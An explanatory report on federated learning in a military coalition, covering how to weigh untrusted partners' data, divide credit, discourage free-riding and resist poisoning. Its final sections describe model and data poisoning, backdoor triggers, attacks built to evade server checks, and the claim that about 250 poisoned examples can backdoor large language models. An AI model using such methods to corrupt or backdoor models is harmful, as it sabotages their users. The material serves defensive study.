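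A curator also has to decide which mistakes are worse. The DAIS ITA summary discusses this choice for FastLAS, a program that learns rules from examples of good and bad decisions. Many such programs choose the shortest rule that fits the examples, which tends to be very general and may permit too much. FastLAS lets its users favour stricter or looser rules, depending on whether wrongly granting access is more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. For training data, a strict rule is suitable if the recipient fears sabotage, or a loose one if it badly needs examples.

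### Mismatched labels and formats

Correct data can look wrong because partners record them differently. The UK may use the label "lorry" where the US uses "truck", or one country may store images at a lower resolution. Verma and colleagues have the curator write translation rules that convert labels and file formats to a common standard. In model-sharing mode, each partner sends statistics about its data to the fusion server, which returns instructions for renaming labels and converting files before training starts.

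An unnoticed mismatch in label codes can make an honest partner seem careless. Suppose Kish's software uses code 1 for trucks and 2 for buses, while the American software does the reverse. Every truck and bus label from Kish will then be wrong, although its annotators made no mistakes. The US could discover this by comparing Kish's labels with the answers of the US model, because swapped codes produce a much more regular pattern of errors than carelessness does. The US could then reverse the swap and use all the data.

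Renaming labels works only when the partners' categories match. If Kish counts armoured carriers as trucks and the US counts them separately, someone has to look at the pictures again and relabel them. The US can do this in data-sharing mode, but in model-sharing mode only Kish can.

### Weighting partners by their distance from a trusted sample

A recipient does not have to accept or reject a data set outright. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight after comparing it with a reference set, a small body of data that the recipient trusts. Their measure of difference, the discrepancy, is

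$$d(S_i, S_T) = \sup_{h \in H} \left| \hat\varepsilon_i(h) - \hat\varepsilon_T(h) \right|,$$

where $S_i$ is the source's data, $S_T$ is the reference set, $H$ is the set of models the recipient might train, and $\hat\varepsilon_i(h)$ and $\hat\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the errors of model $h$ on the two data sets. If some model is wrong on 5% of the American reference set but 45% of Kish's data, the discrepancy is at least 0.40.

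With two classes, the recipient can estimate the discrepancy between two data sets by reversing all the labels in one and training a single model on both. If the original data sets agreed, the reversed labels contradict the others and no model can fit both well, so a good fit means the discrepancy is large.

The recipient then chooses weights $\alpha_i$, which must be non-negative and sum to 1, to minimise

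$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, d(S_i, S_T) + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term penalises sources that differ from the reference set. The second is smallest when the weights are proportional to the number of examples, so it favours using all the data. Konstantinov and Lampert derive both terms from an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance between the terms, and the recipient chooses it by testing different values on the reference set.

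Suppose the US has 100 trusted examples, Kish offers 900, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the discrepancy is zero, Kish's data get 90% of the weight, the same as their share of the examples. Kish's data get 74% at a discrepancy of 0.05 and none at 0.10 or above.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method by classifying Amazon reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. For each product, the recipient had 100 trusted reviews and could also use 100 reviews of every other product. A model trained on the trusted reviews alone was wrong 30.1% of the time. Pooling all the reviews raised the error to 31.2%, even though it added over 95,000 examples and nobody had tampered with them. This shows that accurate data about other products can do harm when a recipient gives them full weight. The weighted method reduced the error to 28.9%, a small gain for so much extra data.

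In their other test, they split photographs of animals into a reference set of 500 and 59 sources of the same size, then corrupted some or all of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighted method was significantly better than using the reference set alone in 442 of 510 comparisons, and better than pooling all the data in 468. It was never significantly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as using the reference set alone.

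The method still works when most sources are bad, so a coalition of three could use it even if two members were unreliable. Methods that take a median of the partners' models failed once more than half were corrupted. However, the corrupted sources in these tests did not try to evade detection. If 99% of Kish's data matched the American reference set and 1% carried a backdoor, the underlying discrepancy could be no more than 0.01, because so few examples can barely change a model's average error.

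Two of the six kinds of damage Konstantinov and Lampert tested were reversible format mismatches. In one, they swapped the red and blue values in each image, and in the other they rearranged the numbers describing each image in a fixed order. The weighted method protected the model by reducing the influence of these sources, but someone who recognised the problem could have recovered all the data from them.

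### Dividing the credit between partners

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with the problem that a partner's apparent contribution depends on when it arrives. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\Pi} \left[ v(S_i^{\Pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\Pi}) \right],$$

where $N$ is the number of partners, $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the data of group $S$, and $S_i^{\Pi}$ is the group that joined before partner $i$ in order $\Pi$. In other words, it is the average improvement that a partner brings across all possible joining orders.

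Suppose the US and the UK could each train a model alone that identifies 60% of test recordings, and Kish alone could reach 40%. The US and the UK patrol similar roads, so together they reach only 66%. Either of them reaches 80% with Kish, and all three together reach 84%. Having no model counts as zero.

| Joining order | US adds | UK adds | Kish adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Kish | 60 | 6 | 18 |
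| US, Kish, UK | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| UK, US, Kish | 6 | 60 | 18 |
| UK, Kish, US | 4 | 60 | 20 |
| Kish, US, UK | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Kish, UK, US | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 29 | 29 | 26 |

Kish's own model is much worse than the other partners' models, but Kish earns almost as much credit because its data overlap less with theirs. The scores add up to 84, the performance of the full coalition. Partners that contribute equally to every group get equal scores, and a partner that improves no group gets zero.

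A simpler score, leave-one-out, measures how much performance falls when one partner leaves. Here the score is 4 points each for the US and the UK, and 18 for Kish. The US and the UK both look dispensable because either can make up for the other's absence, but losing both would reduce accuracy from 84% to 40%.

The Shapley value is better for sharing out rewards than for deciding whether to accept data. If the US and the UK already work together, the relevant figure for that decision is the 18 points Kish would add to their model, not its Shapley value of 26. Small differences between scores may also mean little. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that chance in training makes the scores uncertain, so the three-point gap between Kish and the others could disappear if the partners retrained the models.

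The main practical objection is the amount of computation, since exact scores require a result for every possible group of partners. Three countries form only seven groups, so they hardly need a faster method, but 16 partners form 65,535. In *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), calculating exact scores for 16 partners took just over five hours. The paper's faster method groups partners with similar updates, scores the groups, and divides each group's score among its members. It took half a second and ranked the partners almost identically, with a correlation of 0.985. Other methods test only a sample of the groups. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), sampling reduces the number of evaluations from about $2^n$ to the order of $n \log^2 n$ for $n$ partners.

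### Judging data that nobody else can see

A recipient wants to examine data before agreeing to terms, but an owner that shows its data has already given it away. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) calls this Arrow's information paradox. In model-sharing mode, the owner keeps its data, so the recipient has to judge the data indirectly.

The most direct way to measure what a partner offers is to test its model. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026), the server runs every partner's model on its own test data and turns the accuracy into a quality score. The score fell as partners mislabelled more of their examples, but it was also low for partners that held only a few of the classes, even if their labels were right. If Kish's data contains only boats, its model will fail on American trucks, and the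 score alone can't show whether the cause is bad labels or missing classes. Testing each class separately would help, if the US has some trusted pictures of boats.

Konstantinov and Lampert's method can also work without access to the partner's data. The US could send its reference set to Kish, which would calculate and report the discrepancy. If the reference set is secret, the US could instead send a series of trial models and ask Kish for each model's gradient on Kish's data. Both versions protect Kish's images, but the US has to trust Kish's answers unless secure hardware checks the calculation.

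Some systems exchange summaries of the data. In *PQFed* (2025), partners send noisy numerical features of their examples to a server, which measures how far apart the partners' data are. Its strict setting excludes partners whose data are more than 30% away from the recipient's, and its lenient setting raises that limit to 60%. *TriGuard-FL* has each partner discard examples that lie too far from a common reference and report the average and spread of the rest. The server builds the reference from the partners' own reports, so it needs no trusted test data. In a coalition of three, however, Kish would supply a third of those reports.

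Partners can also exchange information about how they manage their data. In *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026), one partner inspects signed evidence about another's air-quality data, such as whether the data set has working monitoring, without seeing any measurements. Good records make a partner easier to hold to account, but they don't show that its labels are correct. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) judges quality by the number of people who labelled the data, but acknowledges that this number is hard to verify without inspecting the data.

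Shapley scoring requires the server to test different groups of partners, which it cannot do when partners use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals the sum of their updates but hides each individual one. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two substitutes. A partner knows its own update, so it can measure what that update adds to the starting model and what the final model loses without it. The paper's Fair-Private score averages these two measurements and rescales the results so that they add up to the full model's performance. For the three countries above, it gives 28.9, 28.9 and 26.2, very close to the Shapley values.

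In tests on medical images and ordinary photographs with nine simulated partners, the Fair-Private rankings correlated with the true Shapley rankings at 0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. But each partner calculates its own score and could exaggerate it. The other substitute, Everybody-Else, calculates a partner's score from the other partners' measurements. It ranked partners about as well but tends to make the scores too equal. In one example by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, a partner that contributes nothing receives a quarter of the total credit.

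### Rare data and the choice of reference set

A partner with rare, correct data may look worse than one with common data, because its updates differ from everyone else's. Cheng and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays divided among 100 simulated hospitals, some of which held unusual and especially valuable data. They measured how often each method ranked a valuable hospital above another honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. A trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, scored 0.355, so it usually ranked the valuable hospitals lower. Their own method scored 0.988, and it scored 0.99 at distinguishing honest hospitals from those that had swapped diagnoses.

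Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also found that a partner's similarity to the others is a weak indicator of its value. When they scored each partner by how closely its updates resembled the combined update, the average correlation with an approximate Shapley ranking was between 0.00 and 0.21.

Cheng and colleagues' method works because it tests whether an unusual update improves results on a trusted set that represents all the cases of interest. If that set contained no examples of a rare disease, a hospital specialising in it would get no credit for that expertise. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a system for sharing high-speed rail data, therefore keeps every example of a rare event in its test sets but only a fixed proportion of the ordinary examples.

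For the US, the value of Kish's data therefore depends largely on the choice of reference set. If American forces will only ever patrol their own roads, a reference set from those roads is appropriate, and Kish's boat data deserve little weight. If they may have to operate on Kish's coast, the same set would lead them to reject the data they most need. They could collect and label a few hundred of their own recordings on that coast, which would be much cheaper than gathering a full training set. The required sample size is uncertain. Konstantinov and Lampert found that a relatively small sample was enough in their tests, but left the exact trade-off between its size and the benefit for future work.

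If the US can't collect such a sample, it could limit where Kish's data have influence. Verma and colleagues describe a system that works out which kinds of input each partner's training data cover, then uses a partner's model only for those inputs. Where several partners' data overlap, it combines their models. Kish's model would then handle the coast without affecting the American model's performance on roads. The approach requires clear boundaries between kinds of input, which are easier to draw for numerical measurements than for raw images. It also leaves the coast entirely to Kish's model, where the US has no data of its own to check for mistakes or deception.

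## Why good partners may withhold data or leave

A reference set helps the US judge the data Kish offers, but Kish decides what to offer. Collecting and labelling recordings costs money, and in an ordinary federation every partner gets the same model however much it contributed. A federation can therefore end up with little data, or mostly poor data, even if no one attacks it. Most proposed remedies involve paying partners or giving some of them a worse model, which allied states may be unable or unwilling to do.

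### Free-riding

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, describe a partner that weighs accuracy against cost. If each example costs it $c$, then $m$ examples are worth $a(m) - cm$ to it, where $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the resulting model. They use a simplified accuracy curve from learning theory,

$$a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m},$$

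where $a_{opt}$ is the best possible accuracy and $k$ measures the difficulty of the task. A partner training alone stops collecting when another example would add less accuracy than it costs, which happens at $m^* = (k/c^2)^{1/3}$.

Suppose $a_{opt}$ is 0.95 and $k$ is 1. Collecting an example costs the US 1/8,000 and the UK and Kish 1/1,000 each. Alone, the US would collect 400 examples and reach 85% accuracy, and the other two would each collect 100 and reach 75%. If they federate, the US data alone give everyone 85%. One more example would then raise accuracy by only 1/8,000, an eighth of what it would cost the UK or Kish, so both stop collecting. The coalition has 400 examples instead of the 600 its members would have collected separately, and the US gains nothing from federating.

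Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when the partners' data are interchangeable and everyone receives the full model, only the partner with the lowest costs contributes, and it contributes exactly what it would have collected alone. A task that is too expensive for any single partner therefore remains undone, even if the partners could afford it together. Competitors may also not want to contribute all their data, as *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) points out.

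Free-riding can waste more effort when partners hold different data. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, illustrate this with two partners who each often see what the other rarely sees. Suppose 98% of American recordings are of trucks and 2% are of boats, the proportions are reversed for Kish, and both countries need a model that recognises trucks and boats. If training takes only one recording of each type, one recording from each country has a 96% chance of being enough. If Kish contributes nothing, the US needs about 160 recordings for the same chance. This arrangement can last because Kish already has the model it needs and the US can't contribute less without missing its target.

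Procaccia and colleagues also show that partners who each choose their own contribution may never settle on fixed amounts. Even when they do, the most efficient stable outcome can be less efficient than full cooperation by an arbitrarily large factor.

### How a federation unravels

A partner with excellent data may leave because the others' data make its model worse. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. In George Akerlof's classic 1970 example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price. Owners of the best cars withdraw, which lowers the average quality and the price, and then owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows that a federation can collapse for a similar reason.

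In their model, all partners want to perform the same task. Partner $j$'s data have a quality index $\theta_j$, which is Konstantinov and Lampert's discrepancy between its data and the data of that task, so lower is better. If a partner trains alone on $n$ examples, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by, with high probability, at most

$$\varepsilon(\theta, n) = 2\left[\frac{\alpha}{(1+n)^{\gamma}} + \beta + \theta\right],$$

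where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the kind of model and the required confidence. Collecting more examples shrinks the first term but does nothing about $\theta$. For a coalition, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\theta$ is the average of the partners' indices, weighted by how much each contributes.

For example, let $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be zero, and suppose every partner would pay for 20 recordings to lower this error limit by one percentage point. Each partner would then collect 99 recordings if it trained alone, whatever their quality. Let $\theta$ be 0.005 for the US, 0.025 for the UK and 0.065 for Kish, and suppose every contributor supplies 99.

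| Source of the training data | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|
| US | 11.0% |
| UK | 15.0% |
| Kish | 23.0% |
| US, UK and Kish | 12.1% |
| UK and Kish | 16.1% |
| US and UK | 10.1% |

The UK and Kish do better in the full coalition than they would training alone, but the US does worse, so it leaves. The limit for the remaining two then rises to 16.1%. The UK can now do better alone, so it leaves as well.

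A server that knew the quality of everyone's data could prevent this. It could train on only the American and British recordings and still give Kish the model, which would leave all three better off than they were alone. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the best arrangement is generally for everyone to join but only the partners with the best data to contribute. Among the contributors, the server asks for fewer examples from those with better data, because they have less to gain from the coalition and would leave if asked for more. In the example, it could request 80 more recordings from the UK than from the US.

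This arrangement fails if only the partners know the quality of their data and the server relies on the quality they report. A contributor can supply fewer examples by claiming that its data are better than they are, so all contributors claim the highest possible quality and the server asks each for the same amount. Because the real data are worse than claimed, the model is worse than the server expected, and any contributor with better data than the group's average would do better alone. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes are no coalition or a coalition whose sole member is the partner with the worst data.

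The proof assumes that all partners decide at once. Capitaine and colleagues describe the best partner leaving first, then the next best, to explain the result intuitively. The total collapse also depends on the server asking each contributor for as much data as its claims suggest it would agree to supply. If the server left the partners some of the benefit, the coalition could survive some exaggeration. In the example, the US does better with the UK than alone even when both supply the same amount, so it would not leave just because the UK had overstated its quality.

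The proposed remedy is to test the data instead of asking partners about them. Each partner that joins supplies a small random sample, which the server compares with a reference set to estimate $\theta$. The server uses these estimates to decide how much more data to request from each partner. To avoid driving anyone away by mistake, it calculates each request as if that partner's data were slightly better than estimated and everyone else's slightly worse, which lowers the request. With high probability, no partner then gains by leaving the full coalition on its own.

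However, several partners might still gain by leaving together, and the full coalition may not be the only stable outcome. The guarantee also requires a sample small enough that no partner would leave to avoid supplying it. In the example, the maximum sample size is $99 - 4{,}000 \times 0.06 = -141$, so the guarantee does not cover a coalition whose members' data differ this much in quality.

### Splitting into smaller groups

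Partners who leave a federation can also form smaller ones. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out when this happens among honest partners whose data differ. In their simplest case, each partner estimates an average, such as the typical speed of vehicles in its region. Pooling reduces random error but pulls each estimate towards conditions in the other regions. If $N$ is the total number of measurements in group $C$, partner $j$'s expected squared error is

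$$\frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\, \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + \left(\sum_{i \neq j} n_i\right)^2}{N^2},$$

where $\mu_e$ is the noise in the measurements, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between the partners' true averages, and the sums run over the other members of $C$. The table gives the errors for two small partners, A and B, with five measurements each and a large partner, C, with 25, when $\mu_e$ is 10 and $\sigma^2$ is 1.

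| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would most like to work with one small partner, but A and B prefer each other, so the only stable outcome is for A and B to work together and C to train alone. If all the partners have the same number of measurements, they all federate when that number is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$, which is 10 here, and all train alone when it is above. This fits the results from the Brazilian hospitals and the drug companies, where the partners with the most data gained least.

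A stable grouping is not always the best one for the partners as a whole. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) proves that the worst stable grouping has at most nine times the total error of the best grouping, with each partner's error weighted by its amount of data. A coordinator can find the best grouping by adding partners to a group from smallest to largest, stopping at the first one that would do better alone.

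Personalised models can keep the full group together. If each partner can combine everyone's models with whatever weights suit it best, every partner gets its lowest error in the full group, so no subgroup has a reason to leave. To choose the weights, partners need a good estimate of how noisy their data are and how much the data differ between partners. The calculation also treats the amount of data as fixed, so it does not address free-riding.

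### Paying for contributions

A coordinator with a budget could tell each partner how much to contribute and pay for it. Procaccia and colleagues show that finding the cheapest contributions that meet every partner's accuracy target is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Even checking whether a given number of examples is enough for one partner is NP-hard.

They therefore use an approximation. If two candidate models disagree too often on some partner's data, the training set needs at least one example that tells them apart. Suppose a share $q_i$ of partner $i$'s data would do so. If each partner contributes $m_i$ examples, the probability that none of them does is

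$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{m_i}.$$

The logarithm of this probability is a linear function of the contributions, so the coordinator can write a linear constraint for each such pair of models and minimise the total cost by linear programming, a standard method that is fast even for large problems. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models and an acceptable failure probability of $\delta$, the resulting cost is at most $1 + \ln|\mathcal{H}|/\ln(1/\delta)$ times the true minimum. For 1,000 models and a 5% chance of failure, this bound is 3.3 times the minimum. The guarantee is much weaker for infinite families of models.

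The coordinator relies on the partners to describe their data, and they might lie to get a smaller assignment. Procaccia and colleagues remove the incentive by paying partner $i$

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i,$$

which refunds its costs and adds a fixed amount $C_i$. A smaller assignment then saves the partner nothing, and a false description could leave it with a model that misses its target. Honesty is therefore its best policy whatever the others do. For two partners, Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no other payment based on the assigned contributions achieves this. The coordinator has to know everyone's costs and check that they deliver what it assigned. It also needs outside money, although it can make $C_i$ negative to recover some of the cost as a fee.

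Partners can avoid needing outside money by paying one another. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of doing so. In one, each partner receives a benefit equal to its Shapley value. This encourages partners to collect too much data, because the Shapley value partly reflects what their data would add to smaller groups, where each example is worth more. This method also ignores differences in partners' costs, so a partner whose data help the others can end up worse off than if it had trained alone.

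The other method refunds each partner's costs and charges it according to how much it benefits from everyone's data. Under this method, no partner does worse than it would alone, as long as no partner's data harm another's model and each partner's data help at least three members, counting itself. In a coalition of three, this means each partner's data must help all three. The method is also less fair. In one simulation with three partners, one received 139% of its Shapley value and another received 80%.

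### Better models for bigger contributors

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no payments. A partner that contributes no more data than it would have collected alone gets a model no better than its own data would produce. Each example beyond that improves the partner's model by an amount worth slightly more than the example costs to collect, until the partner receives the full joint model.

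Suppose the UK and Kish can now collect data as cheaply as the US, so each of the three would collect 400 examples alone and reach 85% accuracy. Under this scheme, each contributes about 890 examples and receives a model with 91% accuracy. The server never has to hand out a worse model, because the threat of doing so is enough to make the partners contribute. However, the cost of the extra 490 examples cancels out the six points of extra accuracy, so the partners are barely better off than they would be alone, and the benefit goes to the people who use the model. The scheme also assumes that the examples are interchangeable and genuine.

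The risk of losing their reputation can be a similar threat to partners who expect to work together again. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) cites research in which the prospect of later punishment deters free-riding. This approach suits a small coalition whose members know one another, but they could wrongly punish a partner whose data look bad only because they are rare.

### Overstating the value of data

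Rewards for contributing valuable data also give partners a reason to exaggerate its value. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* with three partners, one of which used dishonest data when the server retrained models to calculate scores. The dishonest partner raised its Shapley score by 106% to 210% on average, depending on how the data were divided. Shapley scores always add up to the same total, so the honest partners' combined score fell by the same amount. Leave-one-out scores rose by a factor of more than 500 in one setting.

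The false scores also led the server to choose worse data. In one test, a model trained on the two highest-scoring blocks of data was 83.5% accurate, compared with 89.9% when everyone was honest.

These attacks exploit the practice of scoring parts of a partner's data separately. Zheng and colleagues' alternative, Truth-Shapley, first calculates each partner's total score from models trained on complete data sets, as in the earlier example with the US, the UK and Kish, then divides that total among the parts. The attack had no effect on these scores in any of the tests. The method assumes that a partner believes its real data will produce the best model, and it doesn't protect against a partner that wants the model to fail and doesn't care about its own score.

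### States that cannot pay or exclude one another

Most of this research is aimed at companies or hospitals, so applying it to states takes judgement. Refunding costs is best suited to agencies of a single government, because a common treasury can pay them and audit their spending. Allies could set up a joint fund or pay in kind, for instance with satellite images or computing time.

Giving a smaller contributor a worse model is harder to justify in a joint operation. If British troops mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the Americans beside them may suffer too. The UK would know this and might not believe a US threat to give it a worse model. The US could more credibly threaten to withhold something less dangerous to go without, such as models for tasks outside the operation.

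Testing samples is probably the most suitable of these remedies for checking quality, because it requires neither payments nor exclusion. A joint inspection team could choose Kish's sample. Personalised models also avoid payments and exclusion, and they give a state with unusual data a reason to stay. Neither remedy makes a state spend more on collecting data.

The coalition may decide to tolerate some free-riding. If the US would collect its truck recordings anyway, it loses little by letting the UK use the resulting model. Free-riding matters more when a partner withholds data that the others can't easily replace, such as Kish's recordings of boats, so the US should focus whatever money or favours it can offer on partners with such data.

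## Poisoning by a partner

Unlike a free-rider, which adds nothing to a shared model, a hostile partner can make the model worse. In one experiment, a single malicious participant among ten made a model misclassify a chosen image while it stayed accurate on ordinary tests. Collecting more honest data may not prevent such attacks, because some backdoors need about the same number of poisoned examples however much other data there is. There is good evidence that poisoning is a minor threat to federations of millions of phones, but much of that evidence does not apply to a coalition of five states, where one hostile partner is a fifth of the membership.

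### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that even small damage can be a serious threat. If a model that should be 85% accurate reaches only 80%, its owners have nothing to compare it with and may assume that 80% is the best they can get. Larger losses are easier to notice, but they could still break up the federation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that partners may lose confidence in a failing model and withdraw.

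An attacker can also aim for particular errors. Kish might want the model to classify one type of its armoured vehicles as civilian trucks and everything else correctly. If that vehicle is rare in the test set, overall accuracy hardly changes, though testing each vehicle type separately could reveal the error.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model makes the error only when the input contains a trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish natural triggers, such as a striped background behind a car, from artificial ones, such as a mark added to the picture. An attacker who uses a natural trigger may not have to do anything once the model is in use.

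*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared simple mislabelling with backdoors on pictures of digits and clothing. Mislabelling visibly reduced accuracy. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of inputs that contained the trigger, but reduced accuracy on clothing pictures without the trigger by at most 3.3 percentage points, which occurred when a fifth of the data was poisoned. A data curator that accepts any data that raises the model's score could therefore accept a backdoor, as long as the rest of the data was useful.

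### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

A hostile partner can corrupt its training examples and then train as agreed, or it can corrupt the update it sends. In model-sharing mode it can do either, but in data-sharing mode it can only corrupt the examples.

Corrupting the update gives an attacker more freedom, since some updates could not result from training on any real examples, but it also requires more access. An outsider would have to take control of Kish's training software and, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, keep control of it over many rounds. Corrupting the data could be as simple as bribing an annotator, and Kish's government might never know. If the government itself is hostile, it already has access to both the data and the software.

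In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found that a small percentage of participants could substantially reduce a federated model's accuracy and recall by training on mislabelled examples. The attackers could also concentrate the damage on classes of their choice.

### One malicious participant in ten

One of the first studies of a lone attacker came from DAIS ITA, the US-UK research programme that invented Kish. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), researchers from Princeton and IBM simulated federations of 10 and 100 participants, each with one malicious member. The summary in DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* explains that this matters to the military because coalition members would use the shared model for critical decisions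 and need to know how someone could sabotage it.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, on which a centrally trained network was 91.7% accurate. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker but otherwise work well. Plain federated averaging does not limit the size of an update, so the attacker could enlarge its own to outweigh those of the other nine partners. By the fourth round, the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 99% confidence. It still reached good accuracy on the test pictures. The attack also worked on a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

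The server could have detected this first version, because the malicious update on its own produced a much less accurate model than the others did, and its parameters had an unusual distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues then designed attacks to evade such checks. One passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and a more refined one avoided detection in almost every round. The attacks also succeeded against two aggregation rules meant to withstand malicious updates.

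Poisoning the training data alone failed in the same experiment. The attacker added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its data, but the shared model still classified the sandal correctly. In earlier work on centrally trained models, about 50 poisoned examples were enough for this kind of attack. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, which reduced the attacker's update to a tenth of its size.

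These results show that the attack is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how useful it would be in a war. The networks were small, and the main tests concerned a single picture the attacker had chosen in advance. Kish would probably want the model to misclassify every picture of a vehicle, including ones not yet taken. On the other hand, all the participants had similar data, which made a malicious update easier to spot. In a real coalition, honest updates would differ more, so a malicious one could be harder to spot.

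Chakraborty, Alzantot and colleagues (2019) told the alliance that these attacks threaten coalition systems (*Targeted Poisoning Attacks In Coalition Systems Under Incomplete Model Information*). Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019) extended the research to networks without a central server, which matter to forces with poor communications (*Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*).

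### When poisoned data are as harmful as poisoned updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for some kinds of model, a partner can do as much harm with poisoned data as with poisoned updates. A coalition may therefore be unsafe even if it can make every partner train as agreed, despite what the failure of the 1,000 copies might suggest.

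Their proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each partner $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and all partners share a common model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a partner's model fits its data $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows as the partner's model moves away from the common one. Suppose a hostile partner could steer the common model to some target by sending false updates that eventually settle on a fixed value. The theorem states that it could then also supply a data set that brings the common model as close to that target as it likes. The reverse is true as well.

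If a partner's false updates converge, they have the same final effect as if the partner had insisted on one fixed model. A partner can also make the system learn almost any fixed model as that partner's own by supplying enough data that agree with it. The partner can therefore achieve the effect of converging false updates while following the training procedure exactly.

The second step relies on the desirable-sounding assumption that any partner that supplies enough consistent data eventually gets the model it wants, whatever the others do. The theorem also requires the loss to be convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley and training cannot get stuck elsewhere. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the assumption about partners holds for linear and logistic regression, whose losses are convex. Deep neural networks generally do not meet these conditions, so the theory essentially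 applies to them only if the partners keep every layer except the last fixed and train that one together.

The theorem puts no limit on the amount of poisoned data, but an attack in an experiment with handwritten digits needed little. Ten honest participants held 6,000 examples each, and an attacker wanted the common model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 examples against 60,000 honest ones. However, some of the 2,000 contained brightness values that no real image has, so a recipient in data-sharing mode could easily have rejected them. A version with valid images needed significantly more data. Changing the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ so that distant models pulled less strongly on the common model prevented the attacker from manipulating it at will.

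This result is compatible with the failed attack on the sandal. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a deep network and only added copies of one picture, while Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker design its data for the attack. A coalition that trains simple models, such as a logistic regression on sensor readings, could have proof that Kish trained correctly and still know little about how much harm Kish could do.

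### Whether a larger pool dilutes the poison

If Kish poisons some of its examples, the other partners could try to dilute them with honest data. This can work if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples. Earlier research on large language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with an attack that needs 250 examples.

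| Examples in the pool | Poisoned examples needed at a fixed share of 0.1% | Share of the pool if 250 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.025% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0025% |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, a coalition that pools a hundred times as much data forces the attacker to supply a hundred times as many poisoned examples. But if a fixed number is enough, the extra data give no protection, and every new contributor is another possible source of the 250 examples.

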